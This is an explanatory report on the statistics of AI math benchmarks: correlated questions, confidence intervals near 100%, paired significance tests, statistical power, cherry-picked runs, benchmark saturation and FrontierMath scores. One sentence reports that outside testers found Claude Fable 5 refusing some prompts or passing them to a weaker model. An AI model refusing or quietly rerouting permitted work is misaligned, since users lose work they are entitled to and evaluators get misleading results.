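The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. MGSM, a test of grade-school math in several languages, breaks this assumption because its 2,500 questions are translations of only 250 problems. A model that misunderstands a problem in French may well misunderstand it in German too.

Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of different questions in the same group:

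corrected variance = usual variance + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum counts each pair in both orders. A product is positive when the model did better than average on both questions or worse than average on both, so the variance increases when questions in the same group tend to have similar results. If all the questions in a group always have the same result, the group counts as one question. When Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

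A shorter formula is useful for planning a test. If every group has m questions and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, then n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. This is the same calculation that turned Kohli's nine judges into about two.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how reusing question templates affects the margin of error. The test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K questions into templates and generates variants of each. A small math model answered the questions, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. When each problem came from a different template, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The estimated correlation between results on variants of the same template was 0.74, so those 100 problems gave only about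 as much information as 13 independent ones. For these sets, the ordinary 95% interval, which treats every problem as independent, contained the model's true score 51% of the time.

Even a method that allows for groups can fail when there are very few groups. Qiu resampled whole templates to estimate the margin of error, but with ten templates the interval contained the true score only 85% of the time, because ten are too few to show how much templates differ. Widening the ordinary interval worked better when Qiu took the correlation from a pilot run on other questions. On the sets with few templates, the widened interval then contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

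Some ways of grouping questions don't require a correction. On MATH-500, Qiu could make the formula fit by treating each combination of subject and difficulty level as a group, but the extra variation came from drawing question sets with different mixes of subjects and levels. When every set had the same mix, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 99% of the time.

### Near 100% on a small test

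For 29 right answers out of 30, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval from 90% to 103%. The upper end is impossible, and the lower end is too high. The result is worse for a perfect score, such as Claude Opus 4.8's on AIME 2026, because p(1 − p) is then zero and so is the margin of error.

The problem is that the formula uses the observed score in place of the true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets all 30 questions right about 21% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true value. Overall, the supposed 95% interval contains such a model's true accuracy only 78% of the time.

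The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. For each possible accuracy p, it asks whether the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that belongs to p itself. It keeps every p that passes. Suppose the true accuracy is 83.3%. The standard error on 30 questions is then 6.8 points, and 1.96 times that is 13.3, so a score of 96.7% is just within range. This makes 83.3% the lower end of the interval. Solving the same condition for both ends, with p̂ as the observed score and z = 1.96, gives

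(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Right answers out of 30 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 84% to 102% | 79% to 98% |
| 29 | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

For the model with a true accuracy of 95%, the Wilson interval contains the true value 94% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this share falls as low as 89% when a model with the same true accuracy is tested on 11 questions.

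In *Position*, a paper on error bars for small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly. Most of the simulated models were far from 95% accuracy, so these averages understate the problem for the best models.

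The second AIME paper of 2025 has 15 questions. When the usual error bars were computed from MathArena's results on it, some had no width and others went past 100%.

Besides the Wilson interval, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After c right answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 29 out of 30 it runs from 83% to 99%, almost the same as Wilson's. Given the starting assumption, there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies inside this interval, which is what most people wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

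The Bayesian approach is more useful when questions come in groups. In a second simulation, which used grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every test size. Miller's correction had too little coverage on small tests.

The starting assumption is open to criticism, since few people think a leading model is as likely to get 10% of AIME questions right as 95%. Bowyer and colleagues tested cases in which the models were better than the assumption implied. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests but improved quickly as questions were added, and they generally contained the true score at least as often as the usual method's intervals did.

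Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula works well when its assumptions hold, and Miller recommends it for tests with a large number of questions, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. But Bowyer and colleagues argue that it's hard to know in advance how many questions are enough, while the alternatives take a few lines of code and do no worse on large tests. Other papers also use alternatives on small tests. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adopts the Wilson interval, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* prefers the slightly more cautious Agresti–Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5% in that paper's calculations. For a score of 29 out of 30, avoiding the usual formula matters much more than which alternative is used.

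The Wilson formula assumes one attempt per question. If a tester publishes only an average over several attempts, a cautious reader can use the number of questions as n. For Gemini's 98.13% on 60 questions, this gives about 91% to 99.6%. The interval could be narrower if Gemini's mistakes were scattered over many questions.

### What the interval leaves out

All these intervals cover only errors that average out as the number of questions grows. Flawed questions, grading bias and contamination usually push the score in one direction, and a larger test with the same faults has the same bias. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 95% and the grader rejects 2% of its right answers. It will score about 93.1% on average, however long the test is. As the test gets longer, the interval narrows around the wrong number:

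| Questions | Standard error at 93.1%, in points | How often the 95% interval contains the true 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1 | 61% |
| 1,319 | 0.7 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | less than 0.1% |

Contamination raises a score, and the margin of error doesn't account for this. If a model has memorized the answers to half the questions and gets 90% of the others right, it scores 95%. On 5,000 questions, the interval is 94.4% to 95.6%, well above the 90% it would score on new questions.

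On FrontierMath, the bias from flawed questions was many times larger than the margin of error. GPT-5.5 Pro's old score of 52.4% on the lower tiers had a standard error of 2.9 points, and its reported score after the corrections was twelve standard errors higher.

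## When a difference between two models is statistically significant

Articles that compare AI models rarely check whether chance could explain the gap between their scores. Of the 445 articles on benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined, only 16% backed up their comparisons with a statistical test or a measure of uncertainty (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*). *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial that uses a published paper as a case study, warns that results without such tests may not replicate.

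Suppose Model A gets 475 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 right (95.0%) and Model B gets 482 (96.4%). Model B may be better at this kind of math, or it may have been lucky with these 500 questions. The basic test of whether luck could explain the difference takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### What a p-value means

A significance test starts by assuming the null hypothesis, which is that the two models would have the same accuracy on the set of all possible questions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

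A p-value of 0.04 means that if the two models were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur 4% of the time. It is not the probability that the models are equally good, which also depends on how likely that was before the test. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes to a model, of which 10 really help. If a test with a significance threshold of 0.05 detects 80% of real improvements, it finds 8 of them. It also gives a significant result for about 5% of the 90 useless changes, or 4.5 on average. More than a third of the significant results are then false alarms.

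A statistically significant difference can be small. Two models might score 95.0% and 95.6% on the full MATH test, which has 5,000 questions. If there are 150 questions on which exactly one of the models is right, p is about 0.02 by the method explained below, which makes the difference significant. Yet the better model gets only six more right answers per thousand questions, which few users would notice.

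The confidence intervals of those two scores (94.4% to 95.6% and 95.0% to 96.2%) overlap. So overlapping intervals don't show that a difference is due to chance, at least when both models answered the same questions.

### Only the disagreements count

When two models take the same test, the tester can compare them question by question, which is called a paired comparison. The MATH-500 results might break down like this:

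| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 464 | 11 |
| **Model A wrong** | 18 | 7 |

The 464 questions that both models got right say nothing about which is better, and neither do the 7 that both got wrong. All the evidence is in the other 29, of which Model B won 18 and Model A won 11. If the models are equally good, each of these disagreements is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 29 tosses would split 18 to 11 or more unevenly. With m disagreements, of which the less successful model won k,

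p = 2 × (C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)) / 2ᵐ

where C(m, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from m. (If the disagreements split evenly, p is 1.) For m = 29 and k = 11, this gives about 0.26. Equally good models would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time, so the 1.4-point lead isn't significant.

The same two scores can also give a very different p-value, depending on how many disagreements there are:

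| Only Model A right | Only Model B right | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 11 | 18 | 0.26 |
| 18 | 25 | 0.36 |

Model B is 7 questions ahead in every row. That lead is much stronger evidence that Model B is better if Model A solved no questions that Model B missed than if there were 43 questions that only one of the models solved.

The McNemar test gives a p-value but no margin of error. For that, let dᵢ be Model B's score on question i minus Model A's, and d̄ the average of these differences, which is the gap between the two scores. Miller gives the standard error of the gap as

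standard error = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

This is the formula for a single score, applied to differences. It also works when each model made several attempts at every question and the scores are fractions, whereas the McNemar test works only when each answer is marked right or wrong. In the MATH-500 example the standard error is 1.08 points, so the 95% confidence interval for Model B's lead runs from −0.7 to 3.5 points. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. Here the models could be equally good, but Model B could also be 3 points better.

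A tester who ignored the pairing would combine the two separate standard errors, √(SE_A² + SE_B²), and get 1.28 points. Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller's formula for the saving is

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on the questions. If the two standard errors are about equal, pairing cuts the variance by a share of about r. Here r is 0.30 and the variance falls by 30%. (Miller's own illustration has a correlation of 0.5 and gives the saving as a third, but by the formula it is a half.)

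On FrontierMath, different models largely solve the same problems. In Epoch AI's analysis of many runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, and only one of those problems had not been solved in any other run. ChatGPT Agent was the exception, with 14 problems that no other model solved. It was also the only system in the comparison that could search the web, which may explain many of those 14 solutions.

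Pairing also removes some of the effect of flawed questions. If the answer key is wrong and both models give the correct answer, both lose the point and the question doesn't affect the comparison. But if only one model matches the wrong key, the test counts the question in that model's favor.

Biased grading can create a significant difference or hide one. Gemini 3 Pro's 5.4-point lead over GPT-5 on Omni-MATH disappeared when a different judge model graded the same answers. With 4,181 problems, a gap of that size is about seven standard errors even without pairing, so chance isn't a plausible explanation, but the p-value can't be used to determine which judge graded more accurately.

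Readers outside the company that ran the benchmark usually see only two percentages. Miller recommends that developers also publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. Without these, a reader can still calculate the lowest possible p-value, which occurs when the lower-scoring model got no question right that the other missed. For a lead of g questions, that value is 2/2ᵍ, which is 0.0625 for five questions and 0.031 for six. So if each model answered each question once, a lead of five questions or fewer is never significant at the 0.05 level under this test.

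On a test with 120 questions or fewer, a model that scores above 95% has at most five wrong answers. The scores of two such models can differ by at most five questions, so a single run of each can't show a significant difference between them.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 on FrontierMath

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% in the announcement's table). The table lists 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. These scores correspond to 40 and 36 correct answers on the 41 scored problems.

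Astra's lead of almost ten points over Fable 5 is only four problems, which isn't statistically significant. Astra missed one problem. If Fable 5 missed it too, then Astra solved four problems that Fable 5 missed, Fable 5 solved none that Astra missed, and p is 2/16, or 0.125. If Fable 5 solved it, the split was five to one and p is 0.22. Even a perfect score of 41 wouldn't be significantly better than 36, since p would be 0.0625.

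The same calculation works for the other models in OpenAI's table. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the table below uses 34 correct answers out of 41, or 82.9%, because no whole number of correct answers gives exactly the 83.0% that OpenAI lists.

| Model | Score | Right answers out of 41 | p against Astra if the model also missed Astra's one failure | p if it solved that problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
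| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is significant in both cases. Whether its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is significant depends on a single problem.

These p-values are valid only if the scores are comparable, which is doubtful. OpenAI ran the GPT models itself, in its research environment or through its public interface, and doesn't say who ran the Claude models. The 87.8% may come from Epoch AI, which, according to The Decoder, measured 88% for Fable 5 with its standard software and the highest reasoning effort. If so, the two models may have had different token limits or tools, and a significant difference would reflect the combination of model and settings rather than the model alone.

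Fable 5's score is also in some doubt. A Chinese news article, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), puts it at 90.2%, or 37 problems solved. At that score, the lead would be three problems, and p would be 0.25 or 0.375. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside organisations tested Fable 5, it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If that happened on any FrontierMath problems, the score understates what Fable 5 can do.

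Chance differences of a few problems are normal on this test. In 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 twice, once in the web app and once with its usual software. Each run solved six of the 48 problems, but only four problems were solved in both. GPT-5 Pro solved one more problem than the next model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference Epoch AI described as not statistically significant.

Some comparisons can't be paired. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the old Tier 4, and Epoch AI wanted to know whether OpenAI's models did better on those. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems (7) and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen (11). The model scored 30 points lower on the problems OpenAI had access to, the opposite of what a sceptic would expect. Epoch AI reported that the difference wasn't significant.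 A standard approximation gives p = 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which is safer for such small numbers, gives p = 0.07.

### How many questions it takes

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. To be significant, the observed gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for the number of questions gives

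n = 2.8² × V / δ²

where δ is the true gap and V is the variance of the difference on a single question.

Suppose one model's true accuracy is 95% and the other's is 96%. If each model answers a separate set of questions, V is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0859, and the formula gives about 6,700 questions per model. If both answer the same questions and disagree on 3% of them, V is 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299, and about 2,300 questions are enough.

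The number of questions saved depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on 5.8% of questions, as in the MATH-500 example, the comparison needs about 4,500 questions. If the better model solves everything the weaker one does, they disagree on only 1%, and about 800 questions are enough.

Most math benchmarks are smaller than this. The next table gives the power of several tests to tell 95% from 96% with one attempt per question. For paired comparisons, the calculation assumes that the two models disagree on 3% of questions. The table also gives the smallest gap that could ever be significant in a paired comparison, six questions.

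| Test | Questions | Smallest gap that could be significant, in points | Power, unpaired | Power, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 20 | under 1% | under 1% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 14.6 | under 1% | under 1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.2 | 12% | 25% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.5 | 24% | 56% |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.1 | 67% | 98% |

Only the full MATH test is large enough to detect a one-point difference reliably. On MATH-500, a tester would miss it about three times out of four.

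Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. For the developer with 100 changes, a test with 25% power would find only 2.5 of the 10 real improvements on average, along with the same 4.5 false alarms, so nearly two thirds of the significant results would be false. The real improvements would also look too large. With 15 disagreements on MATH-500, a split is significant only if it is at least 12 to 3, a gap of 1.8 points, so a true lead of one point would look almost twice its real size whenever it passed the test.

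More attempts per question can partly make up for a small test. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the models share, but their random slips are independent and don't cancel. These slips therefore make up a larger share of the noise in a difference than in a single score, and averaging them out helps more. Miller splits V in the same way as the variance of a single score:

V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

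Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. The σ² terms are the average variance between attempts at the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts. If this randomness accounts for half of the 0.0299 in the example, four attempts per question by each model reduce the number of questions needed from about 2,300 to about 1,500. More attempts can't reduce it below about 1,200.

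Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. That calculation uses the saving of a third from the earlier illustration, but with the correct saving of a half, it takes about 730. The recommendation is still sensible, but 1,000 questions is too few for comparing the best models, since two models that both score above 95% are less than 5 points apart and usually within 1 or 2.

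### Many comparisons, best runs and chosen benchmarks

The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one comparison that the tester chose in advance. A leaderboard with ten models has 45 pairs. If all ten models were equally good, up to 2.25 pairs would still differ significantly on average, so a reader who picked out the largest gap would often find it significant.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs the threshold becomes 0.0011, so even a model that loses no disagreements must win at least 11. OpenAI's table has Tier 4 scores for four models besides Astra, so the threshold for comparing Astra with each of them is 0.0125. Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is still significant at that threshold, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol no longer is. The correction makes real differences harder to find, which is a serious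 drawback on tests that already have little power. It is unnecessary if the tester names a single comparison before seeing any results.

Reporting the best of several runs has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of the 41 Tier 4 problems on every attempt. Its average score is 90%, but the best of five runs averages about 95%. If its developer compared that best run with a single run of an equally good rival, the expected gap would be about 5 points. The effect is smaller for models that fail the same problems every time, because their scores hardly vary between runs.

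The scores in OpenAI's table are, according to its notes, "the maximum at any effort". If higher effort improves a model's performance, taking the maximum mostly selects the best setting, which is fair as long as every model gets the same choice of levels. But when several levels perform about equally well, the maximum also selects the luckiest run. A tester can avoid this by choosing the effort level first, then running the test again at that level and publishing the new score.

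It is harder for readers to detect when a company has chosen among benchmarks, because they never see the results it left out. If a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 independent tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one shows a significant lead for its own model. The company could then publish only that result. OpenAI's announcement does include some tests on which Astra scored lower than a rival, such as Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

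### Adding up several tests

Several results in the same direction can be statistically significant together even if none is significant alone. If Model B also beat Model A by 18 disagreements to 11 on two other tests of the same size, its total lead would be 54 to 33. Each result alone has a p-value of 0.26, but together they give about 0.03. This is valid only if the tests have no questions in common, so MATH-500 and the full MATH test don't count as two. The total must also include every test the tester ran, not just the ones Model B won.

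Counting how many tests each model won is a poor substitute. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show why. Dreadnought leads on two of three tests:

| Test | Galleon's lead, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (math in several languages) | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought leads on more benchmarks and by larger margins, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant. HumanEval has just 164 questions, and MGSM repeats each question in several languages, so both results are much less precise than the one on MATH. The tests also measure different skills, so one model could easily be better at math and the other at coding.

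Other tests also provide evidence about Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also has the highest math index so far, 170, but it trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. A lead across several math tests is better evidence than four problems on Tier 4, although Tier 4 may be part of the index. Agreement between tests also can't rule out a bias that affects them all, such as a model having seen many of the questions during training.

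## How a benchmark stops separating the best models

MATH-500 is now barely useful for comparing the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) lists its top five scores: 99.2% for OpenAI's o3, 99.0% for Grok 4, 98.3% for DeepSeek R1, and 98.2% for both GLM-4.5 and Claude Opus 4. First and fifth place are five questions apart, which can't be a statistically significant difference if each model answered each question once.

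### Saturation, stagnation and human level

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are near its ceiling and too close together to distinguish statistically. If the scores are this close but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A better training method could separate the scores on a stagnated benchmark again, but scores on a saturated one are too near the ceiling for that.

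Testers often find it hard to tell which of the two has happened, because they rarely know where the ceiling is. On the three lower tiers of the old FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, GPT-5.5 51.7% and GPT-5.5 Pro 52.4%. Errors in the problems had lowered the ceiling to about 57%, so these models were already close to the best possible score. To anyone unaware of the errors, the models seemed to have stopped improving with about half the problems still out of reach.

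Running a model many more times doesn't show the highest score a benchmark allows. In 2025, Epoch AI randomly picked ten FrontierMath problems that no run had solved and had GPT-5 attempt each another 100 times, but it solved none of them. Epoch AI concluded that more attempts would not let GPT-5 solve many more problems. But about four in ten FrontierMath problems had errors at the time, so GPT-5 may have had no way to earn the point on several of those ten.

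A model can reach human level on a benchmark without saturating it. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 22% on a set of FrontierMath problems used in a human competition, where the average team of mathematicians scored about 19%. At that score, the test still had plenty of room to separate better models from o4-mini. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason and because good human scores are often unavailable.

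Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on which models are being compared. MATH-500 can't separate o3 from Grok 4, but it is still useful for small models, such as those that scored between 85% and 88% when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* distinguishes "ceiling saturation", when the best two or three models score around 95% or more, from "discriminative saturation", when most models score above 90%. It argues that only discriminative saturation makes a test obsolete, since an exam can be good even if a few students ace it. That is true for testing models in general, but a test with ceiling saturation doesn't help someone choose between the two best models.

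### Why scores bunch together near 100%

Halving a model's errors raises a score of 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points, but raises a score of 95% to only 97.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. The table shows these scores on other scales. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers.

| Score | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Right answers per wrong one | Log-odds |
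|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 250 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 2.9 |
| 97.5% | 25 | 39 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 199 | 5.3 |

Log-odds are useful because, in the Rasch model that Truong and colleagues used to find flawed questions, the log-odds of a correct answer equal a language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If all the questions are equally hard, and a language model's ability starts equal to their difficulty and rises one unit at a time, its score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%. The first unit of ability adds 23 percentage points, and the fifth adds about one.

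As scores approach 100%, the same gap in ability produces a smaller gap in scores. Chance errors also shrink, but more slowly. A small gap in ability produces a gap in scores proportional to p(1 − p), while the standard error is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). The number of questions needed to detect the same gap in ability is therefore proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). Detecting it takes about 5 times as many questions at 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%. So even if two models improve equally, a benchmark of fixed size gradually becomes less able to tell them apart.

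Accuracy percentages can make large differences in error rate look small near the top of the scale. On a bar chart, 95% and 97.5% look nearly the same, although the model scoring 95% makes twice as many errors.

Error rates exaggerate small differences when there are few errors. On a 30-question AIME, a model that goes from 28 right answers to 29 halves its error rate. Error rates also include points lost to flawed questions, so if a model halves its real mistakes, its error rate falls by less than half. When scores are very low, the error rate barely changes even if a model solves twice as many problems. Improving from 2% to 4% only lowers it from 98% to 96%.

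Log-odds work equally well at both ends of the scale, but they are infinite for a perfect score and very unstable just below it. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra got 40 of 41 problems right and Claude Fable 5 got 36, a difference of 1.7 in log-odds. That is more than the difference between 50% and 80%, but it comes from only four problems and isn't statistically significant. Log-odds also measure ability only if the questions are sound and about equally hard. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong and a perfect solver never matches them, it scores 98%, which limits its log-odds to 3.9.

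Converting scores to another scale, such as log-odds, doesn't make a test better at separating models, because it stretches the chance error along with the gap between scores. On 500 questions, scores of 95% and 97.5% are 2.1 standard errors apart in percentage points and 2.0 in log-odds, if the two models' errors are independent.

### What sixty benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues studied which benchmarks saturate and why. From 61 reports by AI developers, they selected the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five, then added some from widely cited papers and others to fill gaps. The final 60 include GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2025, MGSM and FrontierMath. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, its size and who had written the questions. They also calculated a saturation index for each benchmark from its top five scores. The index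 ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values mean that the scores are more tightly bunched.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the paper calls high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five. This trend isn't statistically significant on its own, but age remained one of the two strongest factors when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the properties together. They suspect the reason is that developers keep optimizing their models for the same fixed tests, but acknowledge that they can't establish the cause from their data. A simpler explanation is that older tests were written to challenge weaker models, so scores would bunch up even if nobody had optimized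 for them.

Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. The index divides the gap between models by the standard error of that gap, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. If two tests have the same top five scores, the larger one always gets a lower index.

Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark from saturation made no clear difference. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and tests built from templates didn't differ significantly from the rest. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and the paper gives the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example. That protection may not last long, since five models in OpenAI's September 2026 table score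 between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

The most surprising finding is that keeping the test questions private had no detectable benefit, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether privacy helps. Even if all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, Fisher's exact test would not have found a significant difference (p = 0.11). The paper's advice not to rely on secrecy alone is still sensible, because nearly all of FrontierMath's problems are unpublished and models went from under 2% to near-perfect scores in less than two years.

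The paper's appendix works through one math benchmark in detail, MATH-500. Its index is 0.92, which is very high, and the paper lists contamination as a known problem. Other math benchmarks seem to follow the same pattern. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, used the same index to compare types of task and found that every highly saturated math benchmark had a near-perfect top score. On most writing benchmarks, the scores were just as close together but well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that a math problem determines its own answer, while good writing depends partly on taste, which the prompt can't fully specify.

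### How far to trust the saturation index

If s₁ is the best score on a benchmark and s₅ the fifth best, the index is

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the gap, calculated without pairing:

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

When the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, the index falls towards 0.

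The ordinary formula uses the number of questions, n, for m, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n, so 500 questions count as about 22. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the researchers didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size.

This choice matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 97% on 500 questions and the fifth best scores 95%.

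| | With m = √500 | With m = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 5.9 points | 1.2 points |
| R | 0.34 | 1.62 |
| Saturation index | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| The paper's label | high | low |

The same change lowers the index for MATH-500 from 0.92 to 0.14.

Neither column is quite right. A standard error of 5.9 points is far too large for a test with 500 questions, but with the true number of questions, the labels stop making sense. A gap of 1.62 standard errors isn't significant, so these models are statistically alike by the paper's own definition, yet the benchmark is labelled as having low saturation. If chance errors are independent, the average gap between the best and worst of five equally good models is 1.64 standard errors, about the same as the gap here, which gives an index of 0.07. The cut-offs are therefore usable only with the artificially small sample size.

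Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices affected the index's ranking of the 60 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two versions of the index put the benchmarks in the same order.

| Change to the index | Rank correlation with the original | Benchmarks that keep the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Compare first and third place, not first and fifth | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Ignore the number of questions (m = 1) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
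| Use the true number of questions (m = n) | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, so the index is good evidence that MATH-500, at 0.92, is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, at 0.22. The labels are much less reliable, because only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep theirs when the index uses the true number of questions, although most of the others move only to a neighboring label. Using the true number can only lower the index, so the share of benchmarks labeled saturated would fall below the nearly half that the paper reports, perhaps by a lot.

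The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top models are always near it, even when their scores are low. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of several skills, has an index of 0.99, although its top scores are about 79%. The paper describes this as stagnation, but LiveBench still counts towards the 29.

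### FrontierMath, from under 2% to 98%

FrontierMath was meant to avoid becoming saturated as GSM8K and MATH had. 量子位, a Chinese technology news outlet, reports that when the benchmark launched in November 2024, Fields Medalist Terence Tao called some of its problems extremely difficult and thought AI might not solve the hardest for several years. When Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, it suggested on its website that some of the new problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. At that point, all the models together had solved three Tier 4 problems, using correct assumptions that they hadn't fully justified.

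The table gives some of the high scores since then.

| Date | Model | Version of the test | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | best at launch | 1 | under 2% | |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 10% | |
| July 2025 | best at Tier 4's launch | 1 | | about 5% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 38% | 19% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 38% |
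| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | | 98% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | | 100% |

Most of these scores come from Epoch AI's own runs. OpenAI reported Astra's, and LLM Reference took GPT-6.1 Sol's from Epoch AI's data.

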